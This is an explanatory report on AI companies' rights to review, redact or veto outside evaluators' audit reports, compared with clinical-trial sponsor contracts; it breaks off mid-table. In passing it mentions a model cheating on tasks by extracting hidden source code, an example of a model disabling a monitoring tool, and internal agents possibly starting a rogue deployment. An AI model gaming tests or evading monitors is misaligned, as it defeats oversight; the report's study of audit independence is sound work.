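# Keeping AI audit reports honest when the audited company reviews them before release

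## What is company review of an audit report, and why do companies ask for it?

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI let METR use a version without the usual guardrails and read the model's raw reasoning. Because METR had seen sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the write-up before publication (METR, 2026).

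Company review means that when an outsider examines an AI company's model or safety practices, the company sees the report before the public does. Depending on the agreement, the company may only be allowed to read the draft, or it may also be allowed to cut passages, postpone the report or stop it altogether.

When OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the two had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look for confidential material and not try to change the conclusions about safety. METR reports that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

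### Evaluators, audited companies and audits

Here, "evaluator" means any outside body that tests or audits an AI company's models or practices. The "audited company" is the AI company being examined, which gives the evaluator its access.

People in the field use "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a process in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. The paper says an audit can include evaluation, which measures or describes something, such as how well a model writes software, and verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as the amount of computing power used in training. Much of what outside evaluators have published so far is narrower than a full audit.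 METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was mainly a test of capabilities. We use "audit report" for both full audits and this narrower work because the problem of company review arises in the same way.

AI companies also test their own models, and their staff can see far more than any outsider. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why this is not enough. Close-knit teams can miss risks or talk themselves out of doubts, and the company judging whether a model is safe to release also wants to release it. An outsider has less of a stake in the answer. Some evidence shows that outsiders find real problems. Government institutes in Britain and the United States identified safety issues in tests before release, and the developers then addressed them.

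An outsider often cannot see enough to assess the risk without the company's cooperation. Companies that give outsiders access typically do so under custom contracts, which are the source of their right to review the report. The public rarely sees the terms of these contracts.

Outside evaluators do not always publish their findings themselves. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI said it publishes agreed excerpts of evaluators' reports and has the final say over what goes into its system cards (the documents that describe a new model's behaviour and risks). A company that publishes the findings itself hardly needs a right to review them, so the rights described below matter when the evaluator wants to publish under its own name.

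### The review rights, from weakest to strongest

In an invented example, a draft report states that a model disabled the company's monitoring tool in 12 of 40 trials and describes how the model did it. The table lists five review rights in rough order of strength, followed by two powers that can work like a veto even if the contract has no approval clause.

| Power | What the company may do | What could happen to the draft |
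|---|---|---|
| Notice | Read the report before release, with no power to change it | The company reads the finding a week early and prepares a public reply. |
| Factual comment | Point out errors, which the evaluator then decides whether to correct | The company writes that the tool was faulty in two trials, and the evaluator checks its logs before deciding whether to change the count. |
| Redaction right | Require the removal of specified confidential information | The company strikes out the description of the method and leaves the count. |
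| Delay right | Postpone publication for a set or unlimited time | The company holds the report for 60 days while its engineers repair the tool. |
| Approval right | Withhold the consent without which nothing may appear | The company says no, and the finding stays private. |
| Ownership of the data | Control the records on which the report rests | The company keeps the transcripts of the trials, and the evaluator cannot use them to support the count. |
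| Silent exit | Leave the assessment without the public learning that it took part | The company withdraws after seeing the finding, and the report comes out without its name or its results. |

Real agreements don't fit neatly into the table's categories. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date and told them explicitly that this was notice, not a request for approval. The companies commented anyway, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information. The notice had turned into factual comment, but METR kept control of the text.

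How much a company can remove under a redaction right depends mostly on what counts as confidential. Redactions can be modest. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that those to its report on GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, and that none of them affected the conclusions or the tone. But for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Most of what an evaluator learns from weeks with a company's internal documents is non-public, so a redaction right that broad comes close to an approval right.

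METR was still free to disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. A published statement of this kind is called a redaction statement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a related agreement in which OpenAI allows Apollo, another evaluator, to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

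The right to delay publication has a well-regarded precedent in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw commonly give the software's maker time to fix it before they publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, includes "publication and responsible disclosure periods" among the protocols for evaluators who work on its premises. A delay with no end date amounts to a refusal, but a short fixed delay may do less damage than a sweeping right to redact, so the order in the table is only rough.

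A company can hold the right to approve a report without using it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the three METR researchers kept all their conclusions.

Ownership of the data is easier to overlook, because it may be covered in a different clause from publication. An evaluator can be free to publish in principle but have no material it is allowed to publish. For instance, the contract excerpts that accompany OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) include the evaluator's own work product in OpenAI's confidential information.

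Silent exit, in which a company withdraws without readers learning that it took part, can happen even earlier. In its pilot, METR let each company leave for any reason until the company approved the use of its non-public information. The published report names four participants, but under those terms readers can't tell whether a fifth started and dropped out.

### Why companies want to see the draft

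Companies have some good reasons to ask for review, and evaluators accept them. METR called it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidental disclosure of sensitive intellectual property.

Protecting trade secrets is the most obvious reason for company review. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list what a developer may want to keep private: the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are in effect the model itself), its architecture, the training methods, the data, and the procedures for generating answers. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a technical detail that seems unimportant to an outsider could save a rival a lot of money. Evaluators often need these same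 details to understand why a model behaves as it does. An evaluator with more access could accidentally reveal more secrets, which gives the company a stronger case for reviewing the draft.

Companies also want to check whether a report reveals weaknesses they have not yet fixed. A report that explains how a tester got past a model's safeguards can show criminals how to do the same. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation and industry ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to keep such methods out of public reports and send them securely to the developer or a trusted government body.

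Hazardous knowledge raises a similar problem even when the safeguards work. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack may use detailed questions with correct answers. ISED suggests that evaluators withhold the contents of such a dataset and describe how they built and checked it, perhaps with artificial examples. This advice leaves the withholding to the evaluator. Someone should remove dangerous details, but the danger doesn't by itself show that the audited company should make the edits.

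Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for keeping safety information from the public: some of it could be useful to malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. There is a little evidence from outside checks of such claims. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, it examined five redactions, four labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that disclosure would have had some downside for Anthropic in all five cases without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It had a minor objection to the labelling, because one of the four "intellectual property" passages contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property.

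Five redactions by one company are a small sample, and companies can have worse motives. Bucknall and colleagues point out that secrecy about training data can shield a developer from copyright claims. They add that a developer may gain from being vague about which version of a model the evaluator tested, since it could then submit one version for testing and sell another. These details also count as "non-public information", and readers can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

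Finally, outsiders make mistakes. They work quickly, on systems they did not build, and their results can depend on a single judgement call. METR tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly the length of software task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) when it excluded those attempts. METR noticed this problem itself and said that none of the figures was robust. Still, a faulty setting that only the developer's engineers would recognise could plausibly distort a measurement this sensitive.

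Comments from the company can improve a report. Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved part of their methodology after hearing from Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues want audits to give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors, while protecting the conclusions from undue influence. However, a company has much more reason to report errors that make it look bad than errors that flatter it.

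Evaluators also have information to keep secret. A draft that includes sample test questions reveals them to the company that trains the model, and if those questions end up in the training data, the test no longer measures anything useful.

### The comparison with clinical trials

Drug companies have had a similar arrangement with outside researchers for decades. A company that wants to sell a new drug must show that it works and is acceptably safe, so it sponsors a clinical trial, which means it starts the study and usually pays for it. Because the patients are in hospitals, the sponsor signs contracts with hospitals or universities, where an investigator, typically a staff physician, recruits patients and gives them either the drug or a comparison treatment. A protocol written before the first patient enrols specifies who can take part, what the investigators will measure and how statisticians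 will analyse the results. In a large trial, many sites send their records to the sponsor, which may be the only party with the full set. The results are then published in a journal article, which doctors use to decide what to prescribe. The contract commonly specifies who may publish and when the sponsor sees the manuscript. This arrangement closely resembles an AI audit, because a company with money at stake controls access to what is being tested, an outsider makes the findings more credible, and a private contract between them governs what the public can read.

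AI audits differ, mostly in ways that leave them with less protection. A drug company that seeks approval has to submit its trial data to a regulator, whose scientists can examine the results even if no journal article ever appears. Outside AI evaluations have no established equivalent. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes the closest arrangement in a recent agreement. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure.

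Medical journal editors can also reject papers and set conditions that every author must meet. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce post reports on their own websites. This is quicker, but it means no editor can reject a study because the evaluator's contract with the company was unacceptable.

Delays also matter more for AI audits than for drug trials. A drug's active ingredient stays the same, so a good trial can guide doctors for many years. AI companies change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. METR's review of Anthropic's automated R&D risks was published on November 5, 2026, but its conclusions concerned models as they stood on July 15. A two-month hold is usually a nuisance for a trial report, but for an AI audit it could last until the company has a better model than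 the one audited.

In a few respects, AI evaluators, or at least the companies they evaluate, compare well with their counterparts in drug trials. A trial investigator usually follows the sponsor's protocol, while OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. AI companies also have a stronger claim than most drug companies to withhold some details, because publishing them could help someone attack a computer network. Trial sponsors usually pay for the research, whereas Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. But an evaluator can depend on a company without being paid by it. METR says that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that this affected both its decision to offer silent exit and how hard it pushed back on redactions.

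## What review rights do AI companies hold over outside evaluations today?

AI companies still approve or edit many of the short evaluations that outsiders conduct before a model's release. For longer assessments inside the company, the newest agreements mostly let the company remove confidential material and leave the evaluator in control of the rest. The full contracts are rarely public, so this account relies on excerpts OpenAI released and what evaluators have disclosed about their own terms.

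### The contract terms OpenAI published

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations that test its models before release. OpenAI called the excerpts illustrative and did not name the evaluators that had signed the agreements. Some excerpts refer to the evaluator as "Supplier" and another as "Researcher", so they probably come from at least two standard contracts.

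The publication clause allows an evaluator to use its results for research, academic publication and teaching if it meets three conditions. The use must be non-commercial. The evaluator must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission. It must also submit the work to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing it or showing it to anyone else. Even a report with no confidential information needs this approval.

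The clause sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and does not list acceptable reasons for refusing. Elsewhere in the same post, OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy and tries to make publication possible. Its staff may well do so, but OpenAI could delay a report for six months, or reject it because it was embarrassing, without violating the published clause.

The publication clause defines confidential information to include OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using them. Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model in June and finds that it disabled a monitoring tool in 12 of 40 trials. That count is OpenAI's confidential information. If OpenAI releases the model in July and the evaluator wants to publish in August, the count is no longer confidential under this definition, which depends on whether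 the public has the model on the proposed publication date, but the evaluator still needs OpenAI's approval to publish the report.

However, the definition also covers individual versions and snapshots of a model. Evaluators often test early snapshots, or versions without the usual safeguards, to see what the model can do. OpenAI may never release those versions, in which case the results would apparently stay confidential permanently. The same would apply to a model that OpenAI shelved because it tested badly, even though outsiders would probably most want to read those results.

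A separate, even broader confidentiality clause covers whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology, all of the evaluator's work product (whether or not the model is public), and the terms of the agreement itself. The evaluator may use this information only to do its work for OpenAI. The clause exempts information that is already public, that the evaluator can show it already had, or that it lawfully got from someone else. An evaluator therefore presumably keeps control of test questions it wrote beforehand, but not of the model's answers to them. Because the agreement's terms are confidential, an evaluator could need OpenAI's permission just to tell readers that OpenAI had approved the report.

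The excerpt that uses the word "Researcher" is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and a researcher may publish non-commercial results without approval if they come from a version that anyone can use. Results from unreleased versions still need written approval. If OpenAI disclosed something about GPT-5 to a tester in August 2025, the tester would have to wait until August 2027 to publish it, long after newer models had replaced GPT-5.

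The publication clause also has alternative wordings on ownership. Either the evaluator retains the right to use its results, or OpenAI licenses that right back to the evaluator. The second wording makes sense only if OpenAI owns the results.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the money, but they still sign a non-disclosure agreement, so refusing payment does not free them from review.

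### How OpenAI has used its approval right

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 is an early public example of an outside evaluation that needed the company's approval before release. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR assessed whether the model could automate AI research, copy itself and operate outside human control, or sabotage its developer's work. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR noted that this approval requirement did not apply to any other report on its website.

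The same OpenAI teams also had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists that report under November 19, 2025, the day OpenAI published its contract excerpts. The teams had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 as well. OpenAI says it also checked two other evaluators' work for confidentiality and accuracy before publication: Apollo Research's report on o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and an assessment of GPT-5 by the security company Irregular.

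METR could publish parts of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation without approval if they depended only on information that had since become public. This limit on the approval right resembles the more generous of OpenAI's published terms.

The communications team's role is harder to justify than the lawyers'. Lawyers can judge whether a passage reveals a trade secret. Communications staff may need to know what will be published and when, but their job is to protect the company's reputation, so readers may reasonably ask why they need the power to approve it.

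OpenAI seems to have used its review rights lightly. The material it removed from the GPT-5 report included some context about an interim report that METR had given it on August 1, six days before the final report appeared. Sato, who works at METR, thought the review was reasonable for a public document that METR had not intended as formal oversight. Outsiders can't check his account against the removed text. METR has the most reason to complain about unfair edits, which makes his account more credible, but it also needs OpenAI's cooperation for its next evaluation.

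An evaluator can avoid company review if it doesn't need the company's cooperation. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports and marks 12 of them as partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. But for these three, METR did not get the internal documents or staff interviews that a partnership can provide.

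### Anthropic's right to edit METR's summaries

Anthropic has used a different arrangement for short pre-release evaluations. METR (2026) wrote a summary of its work on the model Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic's system card. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. METR disclosed the same procedure for Claude Opus 5.5 later in September (METR, 2026) and for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November (METR, 2026). METR took no payment for any of the three.

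This goes further than a right to comment on facts, because the company could change the text itself and the evaluator could only refuse to endorse the result. METR's sign-off means that Anthropic could not make it endorse a statement it thought false, but the sign-off protects emphasis less. An evaluator might accept a softer adjective or the loss of one awkward example to avoid a dispute days before a launch, and readers could not tell this from the sign-off.

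Anthropic also supplied much of the evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and background information from its own earlier work. METR also ran a few tests itself during ten business days of access. This is a reasonable way to make a quick judgement, but Anthropic provided most of the new facts and could then edit METR's account of them.

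A summary tied to a system card can also be old by the time it appears. METR recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on September 23, 2026, but published them nearly seven weeks later, on November 9. By then, it had published a broader assessment based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment.

### No approval right in the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, from May 2026, was the clearest departure from letting companies approve reports before release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal model and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had a right to approve.

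These terms gave METR enough control to publish the unwelcome conclusion that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission). METR also judged that the agents could not have made it very hard to shut down. It called the terms a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements and described their weaknesses in unusual detail.

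Companies could redact any non-public information about themselves or have METR present it anonymously. METR marked a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It stated at the front of the report that no redacted information was important to those conclusions, except where noted. But the companies also removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark these redactions.

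The redaction statement is useful because it shows whether METR thought the published evidence supported its conclusions. It is less useful to a reader who wants to check METR's reasoning or who has a different question. For example, a detail about one company's weak monitoring might not change a conclusion about four companies, but it might matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust that company.

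METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims itself, without a company removing them, because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. These are ordinary reasons to cut a claim, but METR mentioned the omissions while explaining how its need for good relations with the companies had affected its work. This suggests that METR might have been more likely to keep a flattering claim of the same quality. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which some readers would have wanted.

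No contract clause required any of this. An evaluator that expects to come back next year may censor itself, and removing the company's right to approve the report won't stop that. METR refuses funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies and, above all, depends on them for access.

### AEF-1 and SecureBio's rule on unfavourable results

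Evaluators have tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, publishes the standard *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Without a shared standard, a company that dislikes one evaluator's conditions can look for another evaluator with looser ones.

SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, helped write the AEF-1 standard and has published its own version of the rules. It sends developers its report in advance so that they can identify confidential business information for redaction, but it keeps control of the analysis, interpretation and writing. Developers may not redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, and SecureBio tells readers whether any redactions materially affected its conclusions.

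The rule on unfavourable findings limits the reasons a company may give for a cut. In the example of the disabled monitoring tool, the developer could ask SecureBio to remove a description of the tool's secret design, but it couldn't have the count of 12 in 40 removed for looking bad. The rule is harder to apply when a passage is both confidential and embarrassing, because someone has to decide which is the real reason for the cut, and a company will rarely admit that it is embarrassment.

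SecureBio does not let the developer decide what to withhold about biological hazards. It withholds material that appears in a reference set called BioTIER, or that academics, civil society groups and governments advise it to withhold. It also reports overall statistics so that developers cannot train towards particular questions, keeps some test questions entirely private, and does not give companies the solutions to its other private tests.

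These are SecureBio's rules for its own conduct, and they restrain a developer only if its contract with SecureBio is compatible with them. SecureBio has tested several models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR's report on that model needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI's published clauses would be hard to reconcile with SecureBio's rules. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms, or OpenAI may hold an approval right that it has agreed not to use in ways that conflict with those rules. Which of these is true would matter if SecureBio and OpenAI disagreed over a serious finding.

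When public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so the company can't present a finding out of context. It had already released an independent report on GPT-5.5.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 makes evaluations captured by the industry look independent. He found that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly ban control by one. He gave the hypothetical example of an evaluator who receives a generous job offer from the company he is examining and worries that a critical report will lose him both the job and his next invitation.

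Most of these objections concern people and money, and an evaluator could address them with stricter conflict-of-interest rules. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. He argued that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using the prospect of another invitation to influence an evaluator, and METR's account of its own pilot supports his argument.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories. The letter called for evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. It also called for companies to let evaluators explain where they disagree with each other and with the company's employees. This would help with self-censorship, since a single agreed text can hide disagreements that readers should know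 about.

### The embedded agreements of late 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and sees much more than an outsider who only sends questions to a model. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic has no veto over its risk analysis. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also kept a veto over some of METR's other work, including a review of an Anthropic risk report that METR published five days after the announcement.

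OpenAI followed in November by making pilot agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but welcomed the choice of evaluators.

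The publication terms are better than those OpenAI released a year earlier. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not the removal of a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affected its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This is close to SecureBio's rule, and this time it is part of the terms Apollo has announced for its work with OpenAI.

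Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell Apollo's staff. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. The rule sensibly guards against faulty memories and offhand remarks, but it also lets OpenAI block true statements that Apollo can't verify another way. If OpenAI refuses to attest to a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

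Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI can see the report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce warns that redactions could limit how much of the evidence for its claims it can share. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and, if that isn't enough, directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

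Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce staff will have access to at least one. The most restrictive part of OpenAI's 2025 terms therefore still applies to the models that outsiders know least about. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its overseers, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publicly report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse, and other evaluators could copy the arrangement. Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under.

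Goodfire's arrangement is less like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Such work is legitimate, but the public shouldn't count it as a check on the company.

### Government institutes

Government testers may work under different terms. OpenAI lists its work with CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately from its third-party assessments, so its published clauses may not apply to either. AISI belongs to an international network that has written best-practice guidance for evaluators. On disclosure, the guidance covers what evaluators should choose to share or withhold, but not whether a developer may review or block a government report.

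### The disclosed terms side by side

Each date below is the date of the report, announcement or contract excerpts. The full contract is usually not public, even where an evaluator has described its terms.

| Evaluator and work | Date | Company's rights | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers under OpenAI's published excerpts | November 2025 | Written approval before publication; wide confidentiality; in some contracts, apparent ownership of results | The full contracts, and who signed which clauses |
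| METR on GPT-5 | August 2025 | Approval by OpenAI's communications and legal teams | The removed passages |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Approval by the same teams | The text before review |
| METR, *Frontier Risk Report* | May 2026 | One week's notice, redaction and silent exit; no approval right | The private company reports, and whether any company dropped out |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Approval, with an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material | The text before review |
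| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, with the same terms for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | September to November 2026 | Anthropic may edit; METR signs off | METR's drafts before the edits |
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | October 2026 | Redaction of certain sensitive findings; no veto | The sensitive findings that Anthropic has removed, if any |
| Apollo Research, embedded at OpenAI | November 2026 | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; attestation of employees' statements | Employees' statements that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
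| Transluce, embedded at OpenAI | November 2026 | Advance copy and redaction requests | All results on internal-only models |
| SecureBio, policy for all its assessments | Current policy | Advance copy; developers may identify confidential business information, but may not hide unfavourable results | Hazardous details and protected intellectual property |

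## What did clinical trial contracts let sponsors control?

In most of the industry-run trials that researchers have checked, the drug company could review the article before publication, and in many it could block publication. The contracts are usually private, so the researchers mostly worked from trial protocols, which often say who owns the data and who may publish. Investigators must submit the protocol to a committee for ethical approval, and the committee keeps a copy.

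### The Danish protocols

*Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) compared 44 Danish trial protocols with the journal articles that later reported the trials. Ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. According to *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009), the team used Danish records because it couldn't get access to protocols in Britain.

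In 22 of the 44 trials, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 protocols contained other constraints. *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a blog post about the study, gives as examples requirements that the sponsor review the manuscript or that the manuscript represent the sponsor's views. The other four protocols had no recorded constraint.

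Gøtzsche and colleagues concluded that sponsors could have prevented publication of half the trials and put practical or legal obstacles in the way of most of the others. The protocols gave sponsors many ways to cause delay, so an investigator with a right to publish could still wait a long time to do so. A sponsor could demand a new analysis if it disagreed with the investigators' analysis, or say that there was no money for the analysis or that it had to wait for patent protection.

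Sponsors also had power over trials still running. In 16 of the 44, the sponsor had access to the data as they accumulated, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time and for any reason. Sponsors sometimes need to stop a trial, for instance because patients are being harmed. But a company that can see early results could also stop a trial because its drug is ahead, when part of the lead may be luck, or because the drug is doing badly. Gøtzsche and colleagues wanted independent committees to monitor the data and sponsors to have no access until the trial was over. The silent exit that METR offered companies in its pilot had a similar weakness.

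The journal articles disclosed almost none of this. None of the 44 articles mentioned that the sponsor owned the data or had the right to approve the manuscript. Gøtzsche and colleagues' summary says that none mentioned the sponsor's access to accumulating data either, though Gornall reports that one article did. The authors did not claim to be independent either. According to the blog post, no article stated that the investigators had access to all the data or could submit the manuscript without the sponsor's approval. A careful reader might have noticed the omission, but few people check a paper for missing statements.

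The team then read 44 protocols from 2004 to see whether things had improved. In 61% of them, up from 50% in the earlier group, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Other constraints appeared in 32%, down from 41%. With only 44 protocols in each group, the rise could be chance, but there is no sign that sponsors had given up control over the decade.

The study can't show how often sponsors blocked publication, because every older trial in its sample had led to a published article. If a sponsor had used its veto to keep a trial out of the journals entirely, that trial would not be in the sample.

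### The misconduct complaint

Denmark's drug industry association responded by publicly attacking the researchers' integrity, and then formally accused them of scientific misconduct. Gornall describes the study as apparently uncontroversial and notes that the association bypassed the normal scientific forums for debate.

The complaint probably appears, without names, in UVVU's *Årsberetning 2007* (2008), the annual report of the Danish committees that investigate scientific dishonesty. In April 2007, an association alleged that a group of health researchers had distorted the scientific message in two articles through their interpretation of the underlying data. The case was still open at the end of the year, but the committees eventually cleared the researchers.

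The association had a difficult case to make because UVVU finds misconduct only when someone has misled people about the research, either deliberately or through gross negligence. It does not rule on whether research is good or a theory is correct. The Danish team had counted clauses in documents held by the ethics committees, so anyone who disagreed with the count could in principle have checked the same documents. An evaluator who reports an unwelcome finding about an AI company is in a weaker position if the company owns the only records that could support the finding.

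### The same question in three more countries

Forty-four trials approved by committees in one city area are a small basis for claims about an entire industry. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined a much larger set of 894 protocols for patient trials, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between January 2000 and November 2003. Of these, 647 had some industry involvement. The team did not ask sponsors for permission to read the protocols, because sponsors with poor reporting practices might have refused.

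Of the 647 protocols, 456 (70%) mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of these (86%), the company had the right to disapprove or at least review any manuscript. Another 39 placed no constraint on the investigators, and 24 referred to a separate document that the team could not see.

The figure of 393 combines two different rights. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count protocols that let the company disapprove a submission separately from those that let it review and comment, where any further constraints were unclear. But the wording was so ambiguous that they merged the two categories after a peer reviewer's comment. The published figures therefore don't show how many companies had a veto and how many could only comment. The Danish study doesn't settle this either, because its figure of 22 combines approval with ownership of the data.

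The ambiguity would have been a problem for investigators too. Suppose a protocol says only that the investigator will "submit the manuscript to the company for review." An investigator could read this as a courtesy, while the company's lawyers read it as a condition of publication. If twelve trained researchers can't reliably tell a veto from a right to comment, an investigator in a dispute with a sponsor may not be able to either. An AI evaluator would benefit from a contract stating that the company's comments are not binding.

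The larger study's results for company-sponsored trials were close to the Danish ones. Among the 417 such protocols that mentioned an agreement, 383 (92%) gave the company a right to disapprove or review. In Denmark, 40 of 44 protocols (91%) had some constraint. But another 130 company-sponsored protocols in the larger study mentioned no agreement. Some investigators in those trials may have been free to publish, and others may have signed a restrictive contract that the protocol didn't mention.

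Investigators had more freedom to publish when they ran the trial themselves. The sample included 100 trials in which an investigator had formal responsibility and a company contributed something, such as the drug, part of the funding or logistical help. Only 39 of these protocols mentioned a publication agreement, but 25 of the 39 left the investigator unconstrained, compared with 14 of 417 for company-sponsored trials. Investigators who needed a company's drug were in a similar position to evaluators who need access to a company's model, and many of them still kept their freedom to publish.

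### What the articles told readers

Kasenda and colleagues found a published article for 268 of the trials whose agreements they could read. They compared what each protocol recorded with what the authors reported in the article.

| What the protocol recorded | Article reported a company right to disapprove or review | Article suggested no constraint | Article did not mention an agreement | Total |
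|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company could disapprove or at least review | 45 | 18 | 177 | 240 |
| No constraint by the company | 1 | 7 | 20 | 28 |

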